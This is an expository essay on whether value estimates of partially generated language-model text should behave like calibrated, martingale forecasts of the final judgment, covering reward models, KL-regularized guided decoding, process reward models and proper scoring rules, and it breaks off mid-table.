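# Should value estimates of partial AI outputs behave like calibrated forecasts of final judgments?

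## Forecasting a judgment from an unfinished output

A value estimate forecasts the judgment a text will receive once a language model has finished writing it. A second model reads the text so far and returns a number, such as a 60 percent chance that the answer will be correct. Before the text is complete, software can use such numbers to favor the continuations with the highest estimates (guided generation), remove a risky word, or abandon an answer that is unlikely to be correct.

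Forecasters of weather, elections and basketball games also publish updated probabilities as an event approaches, and statisticians hold these forecasts to two standards. Events forecast at 60 percent should happen 60 percent of the time. The forecasts should also not drift predictably. If tomorrow's forecast is expected to average 70 percent, today's should already be 70 percent. Whether value estimates need to meet these standards depends on what people use them for and on what the standards require of a forecast about text.

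### Why the judgment comes last

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a model as taking a sequence of tokens as input and returning a probability for every token that could come next. A text is generated by repeatedly choosing a token according to those probabilities and adding it to the input. The prefix is the prompt together with the text generated so far. The base model is the language model that would finish the prefix if nothing steered it.

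A text also has to stop. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, handle this with an end symbol, which competes with the ordinary tokens at every step. The probability of a complete text y₁…yₙ is then a product,

p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁…yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y₁…yₙ),

where the bar means "given". The next-token probabilities therefore settle how likely the base model is to finish any prefix in any particular way, and a forecast about the finished text has something definite to be right or wrong about.

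The final judgment is the score or verdict given to the completed output by a person, a program or a reward model, which is a model trained to score responses the way people would. Most judges need the complete output. A test suite cannot run half a function, and a response that opens by restating a dangerous request may end in a refusal. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) scores a response only once it is complete, as 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe, and uses forecasts of that score to filter out tokens during generation. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies when a model should give up on a line of reasoning, likewise assigns the whole reward to the last token.

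One shortcut would be to score incomplete texts with a judge meant for complete ones. Nikulkov (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* by training reward models in the usual way from seven language models and having them pick the better of two responses. Given the full responses, they agreed with the preference labels between 83.9 and 93.5 percent of the time. Given only the first half of each response, they agreed between 48.0 and 60.1 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The first halves did contain the information needed to do better, since a reward model that Nikulkov trained to forecast its own final score reached 88.9 percent on them. Ordinary training uses only the score on the final token, so nothing in it makes the scores on earlier tokens meaningful.

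### The exact value

A score for a prefix thus needs a definition of its own. The exact value of a prefix is the average final judgment over all the ways in which the base model might complete it, with each completion counting in proportion to its probability. With x for the prefix, Y for the completed output and J(Y) for its judgment,

V(x) = E[ J(Y) | Y begins with x ].

Statisticians call an average of this kind a conditional expectation. Re and colleagues call it the "oracle potential", Einbinder and colleagues call it the "value function", and in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) it is the true value of a partial response. When the judgment is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the exact value is the probability of passing. Nikulkov cautions that it describes how the text is likely to end, not how good the prefix is in itself. For example, a wrong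 line of algebra has a high exact value if the base model nearly always goes back and fixes it.

Take an output of two tokens. The first token is A or B, with equal probability. The second settles whether the judge approves, and approval follows with probability 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B. Before the first token, the exact value is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

The forecast rises to 0.8 if the first token is A and falls to 0.4 if it is B. After the second token, the forecast is either 1 or 0.

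That line of arithmetic is an instance of the law of iterated expectations, by which an overall average equals the average of the group averages, as long as each group counts in proportion to its size. Sort the possible completions of a prefix x by their next token a. The group that continues with a has probability p(a | x) and an average judgment of V(xa), where xa is the prefix with a appended. Hence

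V(x) = Σ p(a | x) · V(xa),

with the sum running over all tokens and the end symbol, after which the value is simply the judgment. At every prefix, the exact value now equals the average exact value one token later.

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, credit the mathematician Joseph Doob with the general construction, in which the successive conditional expectations of a fixed uncertain quantity form a martingale as information about it grows. The argument isn't specific to text, and *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (2024) gives the same one-line derivation for diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in small steps.

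Papers on reinforcement learning often define the final step differently. *Knowing When to Quit* treats the judgment as a reward on the last step and sets the value of the completed output to 0, since no further reward can come. The sum of the reward and the next value is the same under either convention.

A martingale can change at every step, as long as the expected next value equals the current one. Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy language in which every token is a, b or c with equal probability, and the judge approves any output without a c. If no c has appeared, the exact value with k tokens to go is (2/3)ᵏ. For a five-token output, the value starts at 0.13 and rises through 0.20, 0.30, 0.44 and 0.67 to 1 if no c appears, but the first c drops it to 0 permanently. At 0.30, for example, the next value has a two-thirds chance of being 0.44 and a one-third chance of being 0, which averages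 to 0.30, allowing for rounding.

Bayes's rule determines how far a token moves the value. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, derives the formula for pass-or-fail judgments in an appendix. The new value is the old value multiplied by the token's probability among successful completions and divided by its probability among all completions. In the two-token example, A opens two-thirds of the approved outputs and half of all outputs, so the value after A is 0.6 × (2/3) ÷ (1/2) = 0.8. A token that is equally common in successes and failures doesn't change the value, and filler words should change it little.

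Nobody can compute exact values for a real language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token continuations, and Re and colleagues start from the fact that the set of possible texts is infinite. A rollout samples one completion of the prefix and has the judge rate it. Averaging many rollouts approximates the exact value, but doing so at every token takes a lot of compute. A value estimate avoids this by using a learned model to guess the exact value from one pass over the prefix. The exact value is a martingale by construction, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be one, as Einbinder and colleagues warn of their own estimates.

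### Three conditions on an estimate

An estimator can share some properties of the exact value and lack others, so the two standards for forecasts need to be stated more carefully, as three conditions. In all three, each prefix is weighted by how often the base model produces it, and the estimate for a completed output is the final judgment itself.

Estimates satisfy outcome calibration if, among prefixes with the same estimate v, the final judgments average v. They satisfy the score-level martingale condition if, among prefixes with the same estimate v, the estimates one token later average v. The prefix-level martingale condition requires the average estimate one token later to equal the current estimate at every prefix x separately: V̂(x) = Σ p(a | x) · V̂(xa), where V̂ denotes the estimates.

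Two faulty estimators for the two-token example pull these conditions apart.

| Estimator | Start | After A | After B | Outcome calibration | Score-level condition | Prefix-level condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | holds | holds | holds |
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | holds | holds | fails after A and after B |
| Overconfident | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | fails at 0.9 and 0.3 | fails at 0.9 and 0.3 | fails after A and after B |

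The constant estimator ignores the text and always gives 0.6, which is right on average because 60 percent of outputs win approval. Outcome calibration and the score-level condition both pool prefixes A and B, which together lead to approval 60 percent of the time. For prefix A alone, however, the judgments average 0.8. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes a similar case in which a weather forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of rain every day of the year. The forecaster may be calibrated, if it rains on 30 percent of days, and still tell people very little. Such a forecaster lacks informativeness, which for value estimates means how well they separate the prefixes that will become good outputs from those that will not.

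Calibration is a weak requirement because a forecast is calibrated exactly when it equals the average outcome given some body of information, however poor (*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, 2017). The constant 0.6, for example, is the correct forecast for someone who cannot see the text. We can therefore require calibration relative to more or less information. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes the range, from the forecast alone to everything available at the time, which for a value estimate is the prefix.

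The overconfident estimator correctly ranks A above B, but its estimate is too high for A and too low for B. The estimates are consistent with each other at the start, where they satisfy even the prefix-level condition, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The error appears only when they are compared with the final judgments, because outputs with an estimate of 0.9 are approved 80 percent of the time and outputs with an estimate of 0.3 are approved 40 percent of the time. For a program that only has to choose between A and B, this estimator is still better than the constant one, which gives both the same value. But a program that samples in proportion to the estimates would pick A three times as often as B, rather than twice as often, as it would with the exact values.

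In the table, outcome calibration and the score-level condition either both hold or both fail. In longer outputs, outcome calibration can hold while the score-level condition fails. Suppose a filler token comes between the first token and the one that settles the verdict, and an estimator gives 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B, but returns to 0.6 after the filler in both cases. Outcome calibration holds because the approval rate at each of these estimates matches the estimate. The score-level condition fails because an estimate of 0.8 is always followed by 0.6, so the change is entirely predictable.

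Conversely, an estimator can pass every one-step comparison between scores, with true verdicts at the end, and still be miscalibrated two steps out. Suppose the filler is a comma or a dash, with equal probability. Directly after the first token, the estimate is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. After a comma it becomes 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, and after a dash it is 0.6 for both. Each score then equals the average of the scores or verdicts one step later, since 0.7 is midway between 0.8 and 0.6, 0.5 is midway between 0.4 and 0.6, and outputs with a dash are approved 60 percent of the time. But outputs that begin with A are approved 80 percent of the time, while the estimate directly after A is 0.7.

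Keeping track of the earlier estimates closes that particular gap. In the comma-and-dash case, a 0.6 that comes after a 0.7 leads to approval 80 percent of the time, which the current score alone does not reveal. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove the general result for repeated forecasts of one event. They call a sequence calibrated when each forecast matches the distribution of the outcome given that forecast and all the earlier ones. This holds, they show, exactly when the forecasts, with the outcome itself attached as the last entry, form a martingale relative to their own history. (The word "calibrated" needs watching. Foster and Stine apply it to the agreement between earlier and later forecasts, where no outcome need have arrived.)

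A constant estimate of 0.6 satisfies even Wilkinson and Ferro's condition, which is stronger than outcome calibration, because a history of identical estimates holds no more information than one of them. Distinguishing A from B requires looking at the prefix itself.

### Working backward from the last token

The prefix-level condition is much stricter. If the estimates for completed outputs are correct, only the exact values satisfy it.

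The proof works backward from completed outputs. It assumes that outputs have a maximum length and that V̂ equals the final judgment for every completed output. If a prefix is so long that any next token completes the output, the prefix-level condition sets its estimate to the average of the final judgments one token later, which is the exact value. For a prefix one token shorter, every continuation already has its exact value. The condition again sets the estimate to the average of these values, which is the exact value by the law of iterated expectations. Repeating this step extends the result back to the prompt. In the two-token example, true verdicts require estimates of 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B, which in turn require an estimate of 0.6 at the start.

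Nikulkov proves a lemma of the same form, also by backward induction and for responses of bounded length. Without the length bound, the result can fail. Suppose outputs had no maximum length and ended with probability one-half at each step. An error that doubled with every token would still satisfy the prefix-level condition, because at each step it would be equally likely to double or to become zero at the verdict, leaving its average unchanged. An error can't keep doubling if estimates must lie between 0 and 1, so for probabilities of approval the result holds without a length limit, provided the output is certain to end eventually.

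Averaging the prefix-level equation over all prefixes that share an estimate gives the score-level condition, whatever numbers are assigned to the completed outputs. But outcome calibration depends on those numbers. If they differ from the real judgments, the backward argument still works, but it shows that the estimates are the exact values for a different judge, one who would give the completed outputs those numbers. Rohatgi and colleagues call estimates that meet the prefix-level condition "consistent" and prove that they are the exact values for some other final score.

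Each of the two faulty estimators is a perfect forecast for some judge. The constant 0.6, if it also covers completed outputs, is perfect for a judge who gives everything 0.6. The overconfident estimator is perfect for a judge biased toward A. For example, this judge might give half marks to failed outputs that begin with A and only three-quarter marks to good outputs that begin with B. The average mark would then be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for outputs that begin with A, and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for those that begin with B. No comparison among the estimates could distinguish this judge from the real one.

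Learned estimates may not be exact for any judge because, as Rohatgi and colleagues observe, fitting a model to sampled outcomes does not inherently make its estimates consistent. The training data can also introduce a substitute judge. Nikulkov would ideally forecast the true reward, but the data record only which of two responses people preferred, so the target is the reward model's score for the finished response. Even an estimator that predicted this score perfectly would be right about people's judgments only where the reward model is.

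## Choosing what the estimate should forecast

An estimate can predict one judge perfectly and another poorly, so a designer first has to choose the judge. The choice of language model to finish the output matters as much, since a strong model may produce a good output from a prefix that a weak one would finish badly. The choice of scale is equally important, because averaging the judgments and averaging some function of them give different forecasts.

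If every completed output has a fixed number assigned to it and a fixed model writes the rest of the text, the average of that number given the prefix is a martingale while that model is writing. This is because the grouping argument behind the exact value works for any number assigned to completed outputs. Even a perfect estimator of a quantity not defined this way may drift predictably.

### The average judgment

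The simplest choice is to average the judgment itself over the base model's completions, which gives the exact value. Controlled Decoding, a guidance method by Mudgal and colleagues, trains its prefix scorer toward this target. The target suits a program that must decide whether a half-written answer is worth finishing, if the base model will write the rest.

Rollouts measure it directly but noisily. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the "soft" label of a reasoning step as the share of sampled continuations that reach the correct answer. In the two-token example, soft labels average 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B, however many rollouts go into each label.

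Some training methods use the change in value rather than the value itself. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li et al., 2024) defines the reward for a step as the value after it minus the value before it. With exact values, token A earns +0.2 and token B earns −0.2. Such rewards always average zero over the base model's own next steps, which is another form of the martingale property. They therefore measure a step against what the base model would usually have written at that point.

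### A penalty for leaving the base model

If guided generation favors high scores too strongly, it may produce text that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base model, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute the divergence, divide each output's probability under the guided model by its probability under the base model, take the logarithm, and average over the guided model's outputs. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and a smaller β permits larger departures.

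This literature calls the final judgment of a completed output Y its reward, written r(Y). The guided model with the highest average reward after the penalty multiplies the base model's probability of each completed output by exp(r(Y)/β), called the tilt, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, the tilt for an approved output is e ≈ 2.72 times the tilt for a rejected one.

Generating such outputs one token at a time requires the average tilt of each prefix,

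T(x) = E[ exp(r(Y)/β) | Y begins with x ].

The outputs that begin with x have a total weight of p(x) · T(x), so the guided model should choose token a after x with probability

p(a | x) · T(xa) / T(x).

These probabilities sum to 1 only if T(x) = Σ p(a | x) · T(xa). This is the prefix-level martingale condition, and T meets it because T is an average of a fixed number attached to each completed output. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call T the optimal "twist function" in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, and they allow any non-negative weight on completed outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues treat weights of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection as a separate case. With these weights, T is the approval probability and the guided model produces only approved outputs.

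The regularized value puts T back on the scale of the reward:

Q(x) = β log T(x) = β log E[ exp(r(Y)/β) | Y begins with x ].

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, reach the same formula from the other end of the text. They start at the last token and work backward, at each prefix choosing the next-token probabilities that best trade reward against penalty. The value of a prefix is then

Q(x) = β log Σ p(a | x) · exp(Q(xa)/β).

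Dividing by β and exponentiating removes the logarithm. Since the prefix and the next token determine the new prefix, the steps then combine into one average over completions. Q(x) is therefore the highest average reward, net of the penalty, that any guided model can get from x onward.

In the two-token example with β = 1, the average tilt is 0.8e + 0.2 = 2.375 after A and 0.4e + 0.6 = 1.687 after B.

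| Quantity | Start | After A | After B | Average after the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval probability | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average tilt, exp(Q/β) | 2.031 | 2.375 | 1.687 | 2.031 |
| Regularized value, Q | 0.709 | 0.865 | 0.523 | 0.694 |
| Best achievable judgment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every entry is exact, yet under the base model Q falls on average from 0.709 to 0.694 after the first token. This happens because the logarithm curves downward, so an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. Under the guided model, which picks A with probability 0.585, the average Q instead rises to 0.723, and the increase of 0.014 equals the penalty at that step. A drift test on Q would therefore reject an exact estimator, although the same estimator would pass if the test were applied to exp(Q/β) on text from the base model.

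For pass-or-fail judgments, the choice of scale matters little. If p is the approval probability, then T = 1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1), which is linear in p. A designer can train an ordinary probability forecast, check it as one, and convert it afterward for any β. For graded judgments, a forecast of the average score is not enough. A prefix that always ends with a score of 0.5 has the same average as one that ends with 0 or 1 equally often. But the first has a regularized value of 0.5 for any β, while the second has 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.93 with β = 0.1. Zhou and colleagues therefore train their estimator, also called Q♯, to forecast the whole distribution of final scores, from which it can compute Q for any β.

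Controlled Decoding weights each token by exp(V/β), using the plain average V where Q belongs. Zhou and colleagues show the harm with a choice between two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The plain averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so as β shrinks toward 0, Controlled Decoding always goes left. But on the right branch, the guided model can choose again later and take the path with a reward of 1. Regularized values account for those later choices, and at β = 0.1 they are 0.10 on the left and 0.70 on the right.

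The plain average can also push too hard toward a good prefix. In the two-token example with β = 0.1, weighting by exp(V/β) favors A over B by about 55 to 1, while the correct tilt favors it by 2 to 1. Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 43.9 percent without guidance, 45.3 percent with the plain average and 46.7 percent with Q♯. The accuracy gap between the two methods is weak evidence for the regularized target on its own, because Q♯ also differs from the published Controlled Decoding in its loss function and in collecting new data under its own guidance, and each of these choices added about one or two points in the ablations. The KL divergence was about three times as high with the plain average (26.8) as with Q♯ (8.69), as the theory would lead one to expect.

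An estimator can also satisfy the condition on exp(Q/β) by design. Yuan and colleagues define the reward of a response as β times the logarithm of its probability under a trainable language model divided by its probability under the base model. They train the model only on verdicts for complete responses. The same formula applied to a prefix gives exactly that prefix's regularized value, because the trainable model's probabilities for all possible continuations sum to 1. This avoids collecting step labels from rollouts, which in their setup took 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on complete responses. But the formula is exact for any setting of the model's parameters, even random ones, so the values may be those of a judge other than the intended one.

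### The best achievable judgment

Another target is the score of the best completion the base model could produce. Yuan and colleagues prove that the regularized value lies between the plain average and this maximum. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks to zero.

The maximum is not a martingale under the base model. A new token can rule out the best completion but can't add a better one, so the maximum never rises. In the two-token example, it stays at 1 until the verdict, then falls by an average of 0.2 after A and 0.6 after B. It would stay constant only for a model that always chose the best next token, so it is a forecast for that model and is optimistic about what the base model will write.

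The maximum can also be uninformative. A and B both have a maximum of 1 because both allow approval, even though A leads to approval twice as often. If a model can notice and repair its mistakes, almost every prefix has some excellent completion. Regularized values avoid this problem even when β is small. At β = 0.1, they are 0.98 after A and 0.91 after B, and guidance divides the difference by β before exponentiating it, which restores the factor of 2.

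Many process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning, learn from a rough version of this target. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* defines a "hard" label that is 1 if at least one sampled continuation, or rollout, reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. With eight rollouts, the hard label in the two-token example would be 1 after A more than 99.99 percent of the time and 1 after B 98.3 percent of the time. With one rollout, it would equal the soft label. The number of rollouts therefore affects what the target is, as well as how precisely it is estimated.

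Yuan and colleagues say that hard labels overestimate the value of a step, and that soft labels underestimate it because a limited model rarely solves difficult problems. They conclude that their own estimate, which lies between the two, could be more accurate. But a soft label is an unbiased estimate of how often that limited model will succeed, and is too low only as a forecast for a stronger model.

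### Whether the current step is correct

A scorer can also grade the work done so far without forecasting anything. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish process reward models, which in their usage check whether the current step is right, from value models, which predict whether the final answer will be right. Their scores can differ when the model being scored repairs a wrong step, as in the earlier algebra example, or blunders after a correct one.

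Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained one process reward model on about 860,000 solutions with rollout labels and another on about 264,000 samples whose steps people had marked as right or wrong. They tested both on ProcessBench, which requires finding the first faulty step in a solution. The model with human labels scored 56.5 and the model with rollout labels 40.1, on an F1 measure that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. When the models instead had to choose the best of eight answers, judged by the final answer alone, the model with rollout labels reached 65.9 percent accuracy and the model with human labels 64.9 percent. A majority vote among the eight answers beat both, at 66.2 percent. The differences on this second test are small, but the reversal would be expected if each model is better at what it learned to predict.

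A perfect step checker need not satisfy a martingale condition. Suppose its score is 1 while every step so far is correct and 0 from the first error onward, and suppose the base model makes an error in one step out of ten. When the current score is 1, the next score averages 0.9. The average falls because the current score doesn't account for future errors. If the checker reports a probability that the step is correct, that probability can still be calibrated, but it should be compared with whether the step is correct.

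Step correctness becomes a forecast of the final judgment if the judge approves a solution only when every step is right. The probability of approval is then a martingale, as it was in the toy language whose judge rejected any output containing a c. Designers who care about sound reasoning can therefore have a forecast with this property, but they need a judge who reads the reasoning as well as the answer.

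### Reward models trained on complete responses

Many reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂ and sets the probability that the first is preferred to σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged, and a single score is not itself a probability.

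*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) guides text generation with a reward model trained on full responses, without retraining it for prefixes. It appends each of the most likely next tokens to the text, scores the result with the reward model as though it were a full response, and adds a weighted version of that score to the base model's own score for the token. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, this raised the average reward by 19.56 percent over always taking the base model's most likely token. GPT-4 rated the guided response as better or equal in 64.33 percent of comparisons. These ratings are the more independent evidence, because the same reward model both steered the text and measured the average reward. Raising the weight increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it.

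*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that training such a reward model does not determine its scores for prefixes. The proof splits the score of a complete response into one contribution per token. Training constrains only the total, and many sets of contributions add up to the same total. At one extreme, every token but the last contributes zero. This reward model would rank complete responses perfectly, but guided generation would match the base model until the final token.

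Under the theorem, prefix scores can be arbitrary, but a real network's scores need not be. In Nikulkov's tests on half-finished responses, scores agreed with people's preferences at close to the chance rate. Rashid and colleagues had two people pick the more promising of two partial summaries. A reward model trained on full summaries agreed with them on 50 percent of pairs cut to a quarter of their length, 43 percent of those cut to half, 50 percent of those cut to three-quarters, and 80 percent of complete pairs. The sample had only 40 pairs, split among the four lengths. ARGS still improved on unguided text, so its prefix scores must have carried some usable information.

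### Reward models trained on prefixes

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to cut both responses to the same length and train the reward model on the resulting prefixes, with the prefix of the better response labeled as the winner. They call the resulting guidance method PARGS. A person comparing the two prefixes might disagree with that label, since the better response may have started badly. But a lemma shows what the labels teach. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model,

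σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)) = the probability that the completion of x₁ is preferred to the completion of x₂,

where the completions follow the distribution of the preference dataset. The difference between two prefix scores is thus a forecast of which completion will win.

This forecast differs from the exact value in three ways. Its completions come from the dataset's responses, which may differ greatly from the base model's. Its outcome is whether the response beats a particular opponent, regardless of the margin. The martingale property holds for the win probability but not for the score, which is on a different scale. For example, if two equally likely tokens lead to win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 against a fixed opponent, the average is 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. But the score differences after the two tokens are 1.39 and −0.41, which average 0.49.

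The lemma also requires a single score per prefix to reproduce every pairwise probability, which may be impossible. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study comparisons that depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who made them. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on random pairs then ranks options by Borda count, their average chance of beating the others, which can differ from the ranking by average utility. The rest of the response is such information for a prefix scorer. A prefix that usually wins narrowly but sometimes loses badly can therefore outrank one with a higher average score.

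Rashid and colleagues prove that, when sampling from these scores, each next-token probability is proportional to a ratio of two separately optimized models, one for prefixes that include the new token and one for prefixes that stop just before it. With exact average tilts, the factors T(xa)/T(x) cancel along the text, leaving only the tilt of the finished output. Prefix preference scores don't generally satisfy the martingale condition this cancellation requires, so the probability of the finished output also depends on the scores of its prefixes. Rashid and colleagues accept this further drawback in exchange for speed, since computing exact tilts would require summing over exponentially many continuations.

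In the main experiment, the methods summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and a separate reward model scored 100 summaries from each. PARGS had an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, 0.32 for Controlled Decoding and −0.11 for the unguided model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that retrains the language model itself, averaged 2.41. The standard errors were between 0.20 and 0.33. Part of PARGS's lead over ARGS came from sampling tokens, whereas ARGS always takes the highest-scoring one. When PARGS also took the highest-scoring token, its average reward was 2.06.

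The advantage was much smaller on dialogue, where PARGS scored −0.88, ARGS −0.97 and Controlled Decoding −1.08. Only PARGS's improvement over the unguided model was statistically significant. The summarization result shows that training on prefixes can make a large difference, but it doesn't show that a win forecast is a better target than an average judgment. Controlled Decoding also puts its average on the wrong scale for penalized guidance, which could explain some of its low scores.

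### The case for scoring the best completion

A year later, several of the same researchers argued in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) that both PARGS and Controlled Decoding forecast the wrong thing. They argue that a prefix that leads to the best possible response should score at least as high as any other prefix, and they construct cases where the earlier methods fail this test.

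Their case against PARGS uses three comparisons. The best response beats a rival, and the rival beats two poor responses that begin like the best one. The best response's opening wins only one of the three comparisons, so PARGS scores it below the rival's opening. The openings' ranking thus depends on how often each leads to bad responses in the dataset, even though everyone agrees on which complete response is best.

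Against Controlled Decoding, they compare a risky prefix with a safe one. The base model's completions of the risky prefix score 6 or −6, equally often, while the safe prefix always leads to 4. The targets rank the prefixes differently.

| Target | Risky prefix | Safe prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Average judgment | 0 | 4 |
| Regularized value, β = 1 | 5.31 | 4 |
| Best achievable judgment | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of beating the other, if the higher score always wins | 0.5 | 0.5 |

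All of these rows are correct. The safe prefix is better by 4 points if the base model will finish the text, but the risky prefix is better if guidance will continue and can steer away from the −6. The regularized value, which penalizes departures from the base model with weight β, favors the risky prefix when β is below about 3 and the safe prefix when β is higher.

Rashid and colleagues go further and argue that a value should not depend on the base model, because guidance is supposed to improve that model. The objection is fair if the aim is only to find the highest-scoring response. It doesn't apply to penalized guidance, where the penalty measures distance from the base model and the optimal tilt for a prefix depends on how likely the base model is to complete it well.

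Their alternative, FaRMA, switches between ordinary preference training on complete responses and training that pulls each prefix's score toward the highest score available one token later. The second kind replaces the average in the prefix-level martingale condition with a maximum. With perfect training, the prefixes of the best response score at least as high as any others. This guarantee is weak because a scorer that gave every prefix the same number would also satisfy it.

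On TL;DR summaries, with a newer base model, FaRMA earned an average reward of 2.05, the same as PPO, against 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding. It took 5 minutes, while the other three guidance methods each took about half an hour, because it scores every possible next token in one pass. FaRMA differs from those methods in both this design and its target, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two raised the reward. The gap between PARGS and ARGS, which was large in the earlier paper, was only 0.10 here, less than either method's standard error.

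A score that forecasts the best completion is also harder to check than one that forecasts the average judgment. Even if every sampled rollout is judged worse than the score predicts, the score could be right, because a better completion may not have been sampled. A forecast of the average can be checked by sampling enough rollouts, because their mean judgment approaches the true average.

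## Training estimates on final judgments

Rollouts can train a forecast of the average judgment as well as check one. The base model completes many prompts, the judge rates each completed output, and the rating becomes the label for that output's prefixes. A learning algorithm then adjusts the estimator to reduce a loss, which measures the mismatch between estimates and labels.

Some mismatch between estimates and labels is unavoidable. In the two-token example, prefix A is labeled 1 in 80 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, but the estimator has to give A a single number. The choice of loss determines which number is best.

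### Losses that lead to the average

Let v be the estimate for a prefix x and J the final judgment. The expected squared error splits into two parts,

E[ (v − J)² | x ] = (v − V(x))² + Var(J | x),

because J − V(x) averages zero over the completions of x, which removes the cross term. The variance doesn't depend on v, so the loss is lowest when v is the exact value. This holds for graded judgments as well as for pass-or-fail ones.

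Log loss, also called cross-entropy, charges −log v when the judge approves and −log(1 − v) when the judge rejects. If approval has probability p, the expected loss is

−p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v),

and its slope is (v − p) / (v(1 − v)). The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is at v = p. The formula also works for labels between 0 and 1. It is linear in the label, so the average label takes the place of p.

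Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if no other report scores as well in expectation. Log loss and the Brier score, which is squared error applied to a probability, are both strictly proper.

Training on absolute error instead pushes estimates to 0 or 1. If a pass-or-fail judgment has probability p of approval, the expected absolute error of an estimate v is p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v. This is linear in v, so the best estimate is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5. In the two-token example, the best estimates are 1 at the start, 1 after A and 0 after B. The average estimate after the first token is then 0.5 rather than 1, which violates the martingale condition.

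Training with absolute error teaches estimates to predict the median judgment. Quantile losses, which penalize overestimates and underestimates at different rates, teach them to predict other percentiles. The loss for the 90th percentile would give both A and B an estimate of 1, since each has more than a 10 percent chance of approval. Medians and other percentiles have no counterpart to the law of iterated expectations, so even perfect forecasts of them can drift predictably.

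The mismatch can also mislead whoever compares the trained estimators. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated the daily value of a volatile asset. A forecaster who knew the true mean each day had an average absolute error of 0.97, while a pessimist who predicted 0.05 every day had 0.96. Squared error put them in the right order, at 5.07 and 7.61. Under mild conditions, as Gneiting explains, the losses that favor the mean are exactly those of the form

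φ(J) − φ(v) − φ′(v)(J − v),

where φ is a convex function. Setting φ(v) = v² gives squared error, and φ(v) = v log v + (1 − v) log(1 − v) gives log loss, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the estimate.

With either loss, an estimator that reached the minimum at every prefix would give the exact values and so meet all three conditions. Rohatgi and colleagues note that this requires unlimited data and a model that can represent the exact values. In practice, limited data, limited models and imperfect optimization all cause errors.

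Those errors can break the martingale condition while leaving calibration intact. For example, an estimator that takes only the latest token as input would learn the calibrated but drifting forecasts of the earlier filler-token example, which return to 0.6 after the filler whether the output began with A or B. Training on final judgments never compares one estimate with the next, so consistency between them comes only as a by-product of accuracy. (Training on later estimates makes that comparison directly.)

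### Calibration as one part of the score

A good Brier score requires more than calibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split it into three terms. Write V̂ for the estimate, C for the average judgment among all prefixes with that estimate, and V for the exact value. For pass-or-fail judgments,

E[(V̂ − J)²] = E[(V̂ − C)²] + E[(C − V)²] + E[V(1 − V)].

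The first term is the calibration error. The second is the information lost when prefixes with different exact values share an estimate. The third is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the exact value. The terms after the first token of the two-token example are as follows.

| Estimator | After A | After B | Calibration error | Lost information | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
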